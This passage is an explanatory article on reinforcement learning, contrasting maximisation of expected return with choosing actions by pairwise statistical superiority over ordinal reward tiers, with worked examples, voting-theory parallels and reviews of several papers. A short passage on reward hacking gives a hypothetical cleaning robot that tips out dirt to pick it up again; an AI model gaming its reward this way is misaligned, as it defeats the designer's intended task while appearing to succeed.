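# Choosing actions by statistical superiority or pairwise preference instead of expected return in reinforcement learning

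## How an agent chooses actions, by average reward or by pairwise comparison

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving rewards for what follows. The agent may control a robot, play a video game or plan a course of medical treatment. Usually the rewards are numbers, and the agent learns to pick the action that leads to the highest total reward on average. A smaller body of work replaces the average with a comparison. Some methods pick the action whose outcomes most often beat those of the other available actions. Others look for a complete plan of behaviour that no other plan beats on balance. The simplest of these methods need to know only which of two outcomes is better, not by how much.

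### States, policies and return

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, describe it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A robot might receive a small negative reward for every movement until it reaches its goal. In a board game, the reward is often zero until the last move wins or loses the game.

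A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions, and one complete run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount on later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later.

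Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce different returns. Policies are usually judged by the mean of these returns, called the expected return. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that has the correct Q-values for the best policy only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which is called the greedy choice.

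In practice the agent has to estimate Q-values from experience. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) starts from Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a table with one estimate per state and action. Suppose the entry for an action is 5. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate of the original action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm moves the entry a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, which makes it 5.5. During training the agent also takes some actions at random, since a purely greedy agent might never return to an action that its early estimates undervalued.

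Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the standard method simplifies the comparison of policies in two steps. A policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories. The standard method maps each trajectory to a number, its return, and then reduces the distribution of returns to its mean. Pairwise comparison doesn't use the mean, and when outcomes are only ranked, it doesn't use numerical returns either.

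### Ordinal rewards and the chance of winning

An ordinal reward, or reward tier, gives only the rank of an outcome. In football, as Fürnkranz and colleagues observe, a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but the differences are hard to quantify. Chess annotators use an ordinal scale when they mark a position as "white is better" or "white has the upper hand". These marks rank positions by how good they are for white, but they don't convert to a percentage of games won.

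Zap and colleagues number the tiers from 1, the worst, to n, the best. Where an environment already supplies numerical rewards, they replace each one with its rank from lowest to highest among the possible rewards, so −100, 0 and 1 become tiers 1, 2 and 3. Adding tiers is meaningless because the scale doesn't imply that two tier 1 outcomes are together as good as one tier 2 outcome. The agent therefore keeps a probability distribution over the tiers for each action and compares the distributions.

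The basic quantity is the pairwise win probability. Draw one outcome from action a and, independently, one from action b. The win probability of a over b is the chance that a's draw has the higher tier, plus half the chance that the two draws tie:

P(a beats b) = Σₒ pₐ(o) × [P(b's tier is below o) + ½ p_b(o)]

The sum runs over all tiers o, and pₐ(o) is the probability that action a leads to tier o. Because a tie counts as half a win, P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) add up to 1, and two actions with identical distributions each get 0.5. The formula treats the two draws as independent, so even if a strong wind would spoil both actions alike, it still pairs windy trials of one action with calm trials of the other.

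With more than two actions, the agent needs one score for each. Zap and colleagues average an action's win probabilities over the other k − 1 actions in the state and call the result the "measure of statistical superiority". Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the same formula and call it the Borda score. It equals the chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative. An action scores 1 only if its worst possible outcome is better than the best outcome of every other action. Because the two win probabilities in each pair of actions sum to 1, the scores in any state average 0.5, however good or bad the state is. Joppen and Fürnkranz therefore warn against comparing scores across states, because an action that scores 0.9 in one state may be worse than an action that scores 0.4 in another.

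### An example with three actions

In this example, each of three actions leads to one of three tiers. Action a leads to tier 1 with probability 0.2 and to tier 3 with probability 0.8. Action b always leads to tier 2. Action c leads to tier 1 or tier 3 with equal probability.

The win probability of a over b is 0.8, because a wins whenever it reaches tier 3. Against c, a tie counts as half a win. When a lands in tier 1, it can at best tie, which adds 0.2 × ½ × 0.5 = 0.05. When a lands in tier 3, it beats c's tier 1 and ties with c's tier 3, which adds 0.8 × (0.5 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.6. The total is 0.65, and the average of 0.8 and 0.65 is 0.725. The same steps give the other rows.

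| Action | Win probability against a | Against b | Against c | Average (superiority) | Expected reward, tiers worth 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward, tiers worth −10, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| b | 0.20 | – | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.50 | – | 0.425 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

If the tiers are worth 1, 2 and 3, a has the highest expected reward. If they are worth −10, 1 and 2, b has the highest and c is far behind. b has a higher expected reward than a when the gap between tiers 1 and 2 is more than four times the gap between tiers 2 and 3. The superiority ranking is a, c, b for any values that keep the tiers in the same order.

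Ignoring the numbers is a strength if they were guesswork, because it protects the ranking from bad guesses. But if tier 1 is a wrecked robot, action a wrecks it one time in five, and the measure doesn't account for how bad that is.

The table also shows that, under pairwise comparison, the order of two actions can depend on a third that the agent may never choose. Actions b and c tie with each other, but c ranks above b because it does better against a. Without a, both would score 0.5. Ranking by expected reward has no such dependence, because each action's expected reward is calculated without reference to the others.

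### Where the measure comes from

The win probability is an old statistic. Its best-known version is the test that Mann and Whitney (1947) published in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*. *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test* (Berry, Mielke and Johnston, 2012) traces essentially the same approach back to Gustav Deuchler in 1914, and shows that Mann and Whitney's test is equivalent to one that the chemist Frank Wilcoxon introduced in 1945. Mann and Whitney sorted the observations from two samples, the x's and the y's, together and counted how often a y comes before an x. In the sequence x, y, x, x, y, x, the first y precedes three x's and the second precedes one, so the count, U, is 4.

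Dividing such a count by the number of pairs gives an estimate of the win probability. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, illustrate it with the scores 2, 3, 4 in one group and 1, 2, 3 in another. With one point for each win and half a point for each tie, the first group's 2 gets 1.5 points, its 3 gets 2.5 and its 4 gets 3, for a total of 7 points from 9 pairs, or 0.78. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, proposed this form as the "A measure of stochastic superiority" and noted that it suits any variable that is at least ordinal.

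Ruscio and Gera also describe a version for several groups, which compares one group with all the others pooled together. This is almost the same as the agent's score, except that pooling gives larger groups more weight, while the agent's average counts every alternative action equally, however often the agent has tried it.

Statisticians liked rank methods partly because extreme values have little effect on them. Ruscio and Gera list insensitivity to outliers among the advantages of their statistic. The same property is more of a problem for an agent, because an outlier in its experience may be a single crash that should determine which action it chooses, rather than a faulty measurement, as it might be in a data set.

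The averaging over alternatives comes from voting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates, A, B, C and D. One way to compute a candidate's Borda count is to add up its votes in every head-to-head contest. B receives 13 votes against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, for a total of 44. C receives 38, A 24 and D 20. The most a candidate could receive is 63, so B's average share is about 0.70 and C's about 0.60. These shares correspond to the agent's scores, with actions in place of candidates and pairs of random draws in place of ballots.

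B has the highest total, but C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and also beats A and D. The Marquis de Condorcet held that a candidate who beats every rival one on one should win. Jean-Charles de Borda held instead that total support across all the pairwise contests matters most, a view that *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* (Barberà and Bossert, 2025) dates to 1781. An agent that maximises statistical superiority follows Borda, so it can pass over an action that beats every other action head to head. Methods that search for a policy no other policy beats are closer to Condorcet's criterion.

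### What counts as an outcome

The formula for the win probability doesn't specify what the agent draws from each action's distribution. In Zap and colleagues' ordinal version of Q-learning, the draw is in effect the tier received at a random future step, with nearer steps more likely to be picked. The algorithm, whose update closely resembles that of ordinary Q-learning, keeps a discounted count of each tier that follows an action. The tier received now counts for 1, the next for γ, and the one after for γ². Dividing the expected counts by their sum gives the probability of each tier at the randomly picked step.

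Other methods compare the results of whole episodes. Fürnkranz and colleagues start from preferences between complete trajectories and allow for pairs that a user cannot rank, for instance when one trajectory is better on one goal and worse on another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) divide earlier work on pairwise preferences into methods that compare full histories and methods that compare only the final states. Their model, the Markov decision contest, compares single state-action pairs, weighted by how often each policy visits them in the long run, so it is closer to the random-step comparison than to a comparison of episodes.

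Joppen and Fürnkranz compare the results of simulated play. To evaluate an action, their program tries it in a simulator, continues with random moves until the game ends or reaches a depth limit, and records how good the last state was. The result depends on the play that follows as well as on the action.

These choices can reverse a decision. Suppose a risky action leads to tier 1 and then tier 3, after which the episode ends, while a steady action leads to tier 2 twice. Without discounting, a random step from the risky action beats a random step from the steady one with probability 0.5, so the two tie. The risky action always wins if only the final state counts, but always loses if a user ranks episodes by their worst moment. Now suppose that only one of four moves reaches tier 3 and the others leave the agent in tier 1. If play is simulated with random moves, the risky action's probability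 of winning on the final state falls from 1 to 0.25, even though a competent player would reach tier 3 every time.

### Comparing outcomes and asking people

Comparing outcomes to choose an action is different from asking people for comparisons to learn a reward. In the second case, a program can fit a numerical reward to people's answers, and it still chooses actions by maximising expected return. Zap and colleagues cite a 2013 example by Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, which approximates a hidden numerical score from a tutor's judgements of trajectories so that an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it.

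Zap and colleagues instead change the rule the agent uses to choose actions. They take their tiers automatically from the numerical rewards of existing test environments, without a tutor.

The two ideas can also be combined. Colaço Carr and colleagues study an agent that optimises directly for a user's preferences, without first converting them into a scalar reward. They skip that step because some pairwise preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, do not fit any scalar reward.

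## The case for maximising expected return

Defenders of expected return regard a preference cycle like the one between A, B and C as a mistake. An agent with those preferences would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It would end up with B again, having paid three fees. Expected return rules out such cycles because it gives every option a single number. Its defenders add that any preferences that meet a few coherence conditions amount to maximising an average, and that an agent can efficiently find the policy that maximises an average.

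### The expected-utility axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates its four axioms. In the list below, A ≽ B means lottery A is at least as good as lottery B.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
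- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every probability p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Both flips give chocolate on tails, so the choice should depend only on what they give on heads.

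Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale. Choices between lotteries therefore determine the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

Defenders can use this to answer the worry that reward numbers are guesswork. In the earlier example with three actions, a designer who is indifferent between action a, with its one-in-five chance of a wrecked robot, and the safe action b has in effect set the gap between the bottom two tiers at four times the gap between the top two. A designer who thinks the chance is too high has set a larger ratio. In this view, a designer who can't put numbers on outcomes can still say which risks are acceptable,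 and those judgements determine the numbers.

The utility function can also include an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent can take 45 for certain or flip a coin for 100 or nothing. The coin flip has the higher average, 50. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain 45 has a utility of about 6.7 and the coin flip has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the 45. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claim that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities in this way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, disputes their general preference for one scalar over multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods.

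When an episode includes several payments, the square root has to apply to their total. Two payments of 50 have a combined utility of 10, but adding their separate square roots gives about 14. The agent therefore needs to receive its utility at the end of the episode and keep track of the running total so that it can take the total into account when choosing actions.

### Solving a long problem one state at a time

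The practical argument for expected return rests on an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to a state where the best action has value 10 or to one where it has value 20. With γ = 0.9, the action has value 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. The agent doesn't need to look further ahead, because the values 10 and 20 already include all later rewards. This works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, a property few other summaries of the return distribution share.

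With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, but the table of Q-values has only 400 entries. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can use value iteration, which starts with any guesses for these entries and repeatedly updates them with the right-hand side of the equation. With γ = 0.9, two tables that differ by at most 100 in any entry will differ by at most 90 after one round and 81 after two. The differences keep shrinking towards zero, so all starting tables converge to the same Q*.

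In a finite MDP with γ below 1, the greedy policy for Q* is optimal. Suppose the agent follows some other policy for n steps and the greedy policy afterwards. Each of the n steps can at best match the greedy choice, so the expected return can't be higher than if the agent had followed the greedy policy throughout. The choice of policy after step n changes the expected return by at most γⁿ times a fixed bound. This goes to zero as n grows, so following the other policy forever can't do better either.

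The greedy policy is deterministic, since randomising between actions gives a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the highest value. It is also stationary, meaning it makes the same choice whenever the agent visits a state. The future depends only on the current state, and the discount factor is the same at every step, so the agent faces the same problem on every visit.

Q-learning reaches the same values without knowing the transition probabilities. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that its table converges to Q* with probability 1 if the MDP is finite, the rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets this condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 doesn't, and it leaves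 the estimates fluctuating around the right values where outcomes are random. The guarantee is for a table in the limit of infinite experience, so it doesn't extend to a neural network that estimates Q-values.

### When the sizes of rewards matter

The case for maximising expected return is strongest when rewards measure a real quantity such as money or time. Suppose a new route to work saves one minute on nine days out of ten and takes an hour longer on the tenth. It is faster than the old route with probability 0.9, but it adds an average of 5.1 minutes a day to the journey. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling should keep the old route, but could not learn this from a record of which route was faster each day.

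*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a general version of this point for language model training. Suppose two developers agree about which of two answers is better on every prompt. Model 1 is better on a medical question and model 2 on a question of style. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1 overall, while the other prefers model 2. Their ordinal comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons picks the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

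As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The raters reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so raters could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 91.7% of the time, and training on choices alone did so 33.3% of the time.

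In a full training run on the collected data, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by how much raters said they would pay, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. The method trained on choices did better on style. These results support the argument that knowing the size of each improvement helps an agent decide which ones to give up. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the theory behind using them assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater.

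### Pairwise feedback as a way to measure reward

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on either. Defenders of expected return reply that comparisons can come from a hidden scalar reward. The usual model of how this happens is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person chooses x over y depends on the difference between their utilities:

P(person chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

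Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The randomness here is in the person's judgement, so they might answer differently if shown the same two outcomes again. The pairwise win probability used in ordinal methods instead reflects randomness in the outcomes, and the outcome in the better tier always wins.

The model predicts that if people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, they will choose A over C at 6 to 1. This rules out cycles of preference. Where the prediction holds, a program can recover the differences in utility from the odds.

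*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents an early algorithm built on this idea. The algorithm assumes that a trajectory's utility is the sum of the utilities of its state-action pairs. It keeps a probability distribution over transition probabilities and utilities. In each round it draws two models from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks the user which trajectory was better. It then updates the distribution. The hard part is credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a trajectory made the user prefer it.

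Novoseller and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm's total expected shortfall against the best policy eventually grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero. Their proof assumes that the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in utility, rather than following the Bradley-Terry curve.

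The experiments covered three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each method. The algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with an algorithm that received the numerical rewards. In one environment, a river-swimming problem with six states, most versions of the algorithm did better when the simulated user made some mistakes, because perfectly consistent answers made it harder to escape a poor policy. The simulated users compared total rewards, with some noise, so the assumption of additive utility was true by construction. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a hidden reward from comparisons, but they don't test whether people's preferences come from such a reward.

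### The Dual-Feedback Actor

A more recent algorithm, the Dual-Feedback Actor, skips the step of estimating a reward. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) introduces it and compares it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that maximises expected return plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy. The bonus keeps the agent exploring.

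The Dual-Feedback Actor uses the policy itself to predict comparisons. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, the predicted probability that a beats b is

π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α)

where α is a positive constant. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the comparisons as well as possible.

The main theorem assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with utility βQ*(s, a), where β measures how consistent the comparisons are and Q* here includes the entropy bonus. The two sets of probabilities match when α times the difference in log-probability between any two actions equals β times the difference in their Q-values. This gives

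π(a | s) ∝ exp((β/α) Q*(s, a))

Khorasani and colleagues prove that only this policy minimises the training loss, if policies are tables that give every action some probability and training samples all pairs of actions equally often. It also maximises expected return plus α/β times the entropy.

The theorem shows that a method trained only on comparisons can reach the same policy as one trained on rewards, provided that whoever compares two actions judges their long-run value under optimal play. Comparisons based only on immediate results would lead the agent to a different policy.

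Khorasani and colleagues tested the Dual-Feedback Actor on six simulated control tasks, with 10 million environment steps and five random seeds for each. It matched or exceeded Soft Actor-Critic on the walking, hopping, swimming and humanoid tasks, with smoother learning curves. On a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, it learned a good policy, while they found no settings that let Soft Actor-Critic learn at all. The Dual-Feedback Actor took longer to run than Soft Actor-Critic, with 8 hours against 6.5 for balancing a pendulum and 9 against 8 for swimming.

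In these six control tasks, the program, not a person, generated each comparison by checking which of two actions had the higher estimated Q-value, and it learned those estimates from numerical rewards. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that numerical rewards "can be dropped without losing performance" once the preference data match the optimal Q-values. The tasks don't establish this, because the preferences still came from numerical rewards.

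In a second test, the algorithm received comparisons between trajectories but no rewards. The agent moved for 20 steps on a 5 × 5 grid, where each chosen move had a 40% chance of being reversed. The Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster than methods that first fitted a reward model, and came close to an algorithm that received the true rewards. A majority vote of 500 simulated annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry model, decided each comparison. If each annotator has a 55% chance of choosing the better trajectory, the majority chooses it about 99% of the time, so the feedback behind the main result was much less noisy than one person's would be. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern with fewer annotators and larger grids.

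Whitfill and Slocum, who also favour maximising a mean reward, doubt that the Bradley-Terry model measures it well. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because people choose about equally consistently in both cases, the model assigns both improvements about the same increase in reward. Most data sets also contain only one comparison for each pair, which is too few to estimate how often people would choose each answer. Recovering rewards from pairwise comparisons therefore works best when people's errors depend on how much better one answer is. If errors depend only on how easy the difference is to see, the model can rank the answers correctly while misjudging how far apart their rewards are.

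### Goals that no scalar reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on earlier history. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

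In one example, an agent moves between two states and has two actions in each. The acceptable policies are those that use a different action in each state. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat the same action are optimal too, which the task forbids. Under the Bellman equation, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately, so a reward can't make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another.

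Abel and colleagues also use linear programming to find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. They applied this method to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. This problem does not arise for a designer who wants one particular deterministic policy, because a reward of 1 for each action that the policy takes, and 0 for any other, makes that policy optimal.

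Bowling and colleagues set out exactly which conditions a goal must meet. They treat goals as preferences between distributions over histories. The four axioms already guarantee a reward, namely the change in utility after each step, but it may depend on the entire history. For a Markov reward they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

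u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. The discount may vary from one experience to another, which lets the result cover discounted, episodic and average-reward problems.

The task with two states breaks the added axiom. Taking action 2 is better after action 1 and worse after action 2, so the earlier action reverses the preference, and no factor between 0 and 1 can do that. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem. Adding history to the state also works for an agent that dislikes variance. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its penalty on variance is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if the state includes the first reward.

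Other goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose a robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A uses 10 units and delivers 5 parcels, and plan B uses 14 and delivers 8, so A is better because B is over the limit. Now suppose the robot has a 50% chance of following plan C, which uses 4 units and delivers 2 parcels, and otherwise follows A or B. Mixing C with A uses 7 units and delivers 3.5 parcels on average, while mixing C with B uses 9 and delivers 5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better, which violates independence. Completeness is also open to question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

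Defenders can reply that such goals are incoherent, or that a richer state or a well-chosen penalty comes close enough. But they can't defend numerical rewards as the only way to let an agent solve a problem step by step. For problems with a fixed number of steps and policies that may depend on the whole history, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) proved in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that replacing part of a lottery with something at least as good never makes the lottery worse. The agent can find the policy by working backwards from the last step, and the Bellman equation is a special case of this method.

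One goal that qualifies is to maximise expected safety and use expected speed only to break ties. This goal violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for even the smallest loss of safety, so no scalar reward can express it. Cyclic preferences don't qualify, because they aren't transitive. That excludes some of the preference margins (signed strengths of preference) that Colaço Carr and colleagues use in Markov decision contests.

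## The case for statistical superiority: ordinal Q-learning

The arguments for expected return assume that a designer can find suitable numerical rewards. Zap and colleagues point out that writing a reward function by hand is often laborious and unintuitive. The agent's behaviour depends on the exact values, so any guesses by the designer influence what the agent learns. Joppen and Fürnkranz go further, calling a numerical reward "necessarily biased" when game states have an order but no meaningful distances between them.

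Ranking outcomes is easier than assigning them numerical rewards. In football, for example, a goal is better than a corner, which is better than a throw-in. Zap and colleagues accept that the choice of order also shapes behaviour, but they think it leaves less room for arbitrary decisions. They recommend ordinal rewards mainly for new environments and those without a natural numerical scale.

Some recent evidence suggests that ranking is easier than scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) used language models to judge outcomes and found that they were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing outcomes directly than when scoring them one at a time. The gap was larger for the stronger judge. This advantage may not carry over fully to reward tiers, because sorting outcomes into tiers means placing each one on a fixed scale, which is closer to scoring than to choosing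 between two outcomes.

Zap and colleagues also expect ordinal rewards to make reward hacking, in which an agent collects high rewards through behaviour the designer didn't intend, easier to fix. They argue that with ordinal rewards, hacking can only come from a mistake in the order, which is easier to correct than a set of numbers. But a correct order doesn't always prevent hacking. Suppose a cleaning robot gets the top tier for picking up dirt, the middle tier for any other movement and the bottom tier for hitting furniture. The robot can still raise its share of top-tier steps by tipping out the dirt and picking it up again.

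Another of their arguments concerns outcomes that no amount of success should offset. With numerical rewards, enough cured patients can make up for one death, unless the designer makes the reward for a death infinitely negative. Zap and colleagues suggest putting such an outcome in the lowest tier and having the agent avoid that tier completely. The agent needs a separate rule for this because cures can also offset deaths under the superiority measure. For example, a treatment that cures 90% of patients and kills the rest has a win probability of 0.9 against one that leaves every patient unchanged.

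### How the agent learns

Ordinal Q-learning stores its discounted tier counts for each action in a vector, D(s, a), with one entry for each tier. The counts assume that the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current best choices afterwards. After each step, the agent updates the vector:

D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + α[eᵢ + γD(s′, π*(s′)) − D(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and i is the tier the agent just received. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The new state is s′, and π*(s′) is the action with the highest superiority there.

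Suppose there are three tiers, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the current vector for action a is (1, 3, 2). The agent takes a, receives a tier 2 reward and arrives in a state whose best action has the vector (0, 2, 4). Discounting that vector gives (0, 1.8, 3.6), and adding 1 to the second entry for the tier 2 reward gives a target of (0, 2.8, 3.6). The agent moves each entry a tenth of the way towards the target, so the new vector is (0.9, 2.98, 2.16). If the step had ended the episode, the target would have been (0, 1, 0).

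To choose an action, the agent first normalises each vector by dividing it by the sum of its entries. The new vector's entries add up to 6.04, so P(s, a) is about (0.149, 0.493, 0.358). Suppose the only other action in the state is b, whose vector (2, 0, 2) gives the probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5). The update raises a's win probability against b from 0.542 to 0.552. It also lowers b's score from 0.458 to 0.448, although the agent has learned nothing new about b.

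The vector contains enough information to recover a Q-value. If the tiers were worth 1, 2 and 3, the estimated return of action a would be 0.9 × 1 + 2.98 × 2 + 2.16 × 3 = 13.34. An agent that chose actions by this sum, both in the current state and in the update, would be doing ordinary Q-learning. The ordinal agent differs only in that it chooses actions by normalising the vectors and comparing the results.

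Zap and colleagues define the method for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. There, the probabilities in P(s, a) describe how the tiers are spread over future steps, not uncertainty about what will happen. The same update also works in random environments, where P(s, a) reflects both the spread and the uncertainty. Zap and colleagues don't prove that the vectors converge.

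### The deep version

A table is practical only if the agent can try each action in each state many times. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the state and outputs a Q-value for every action. The network can estimate values for states the agent has never visited.

The ordinal DQN uses a separate network for each action, with one output per tier, so three actions and five tiers require three networks with five outputs each. The outputs of each network form the vector D(s, a) for its action. The agent normalises and compares these vectors as in the tabular version.

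Zap and colleagues keep three techniques that make ordinary DQNs more stable. The agent stores up to 200,000 past steps and trains on random batches of 64, so that its most recent experience doesn't dominate. A second set of networks supplies the targets and is refreshed only every 300 updates, so the targets don't shift with each update. The main networks choose the best action in the next state and the second set predicts that action's vector, which reduces the tendency to overestimate some actions.

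The ordinal version of DQN uses a separate network for each action, whereas in an ordinary DQN all actions share the same hidden layers. A difference in learning speed between the two could therefore come from the networks rather than from the use of ordinal rewards.

### What normalising leaves out

The agent compares shares of tiers rather than returns, so it ignores the totals of its vectors, which contain information about episode length.

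Suppose one action leads to one step in tier 2 before the episode ends, and another leads to ten. With γ = 0.9, their discounted totals are 1 and about 6.5. Normalising gives both actions a probability of 1 for tier 2, so they tie. An ordinary agent would prefer the longer episode if tier 2 were worth +1 and the shorter one if it were worth −1.

The discounted shares still carry some information about episode length if the last step has its own tier. Suppose a walking robot receives tier 2 for each step on which it stays upright and tier 1 for the step on which it falls. Tier 1 has a discounted share of 5.9% if the robot falls on the tenth step and 1.5% if it falls on the twentieth. The agent therefore prefers to fall later, even though it has no record of the total.

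In other cases, normalising leads to a poor choice. Suppose a delivery robot receives tier 3 for each delivery and tier 2 for recharging. It can either make one delivery and end the episode, or make nine deliveries and recharge once. Without discounting, a random step from the first plan beats a random step from the second with probability 0.55, counting ties as half a win, so the agent prefers one delivery to nine.

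This difficulty arises because an ordinal scale has no zero. With numerical rewards, an episode that has ended gets zero reward from then on, so an extra step is worth taking if its reward is positive and worth avoiding if it is negative. A designer could supply the missing information by extending all episodes to the same length with steps in a "finished" tier. If that tier ranks below recharging, the plan with nine deliveries wins. The designer still doesn't have to set any numbers, but must decide how stopping ranks against everything else that can happen.

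### The measure as an expected utility

The superiority measure looks like an alternative to expected utility, but within a single state it is a form of it. The score F(a) of an action is its average win probability against the other k − 1 actions. In each of these win probabilities, the term pₐ(o), the probability that a leads to tier o, is the same. It can therefore move outside the average:

F(a) = Σₒ pₐ(o) × [average over b ≠ a of P(b's tier is below o) + ½ p_b(o)]

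The expression in brackets is the average rank of tier o among the outcomes of the competing actions. It is 0 for a tier below all their outcomes and 1 for a tier above all of them. F(a) is therefore an expected utility in which each tier's utility is its average rank.

As written, each action has its own utility function, because each has different competitors. Including the action itself in the average removes this difference. Let u(o) be the average rank of tier o among the outcomes of all k actions. Since any action has a win probability of 0.5 against an independent copy of itself,

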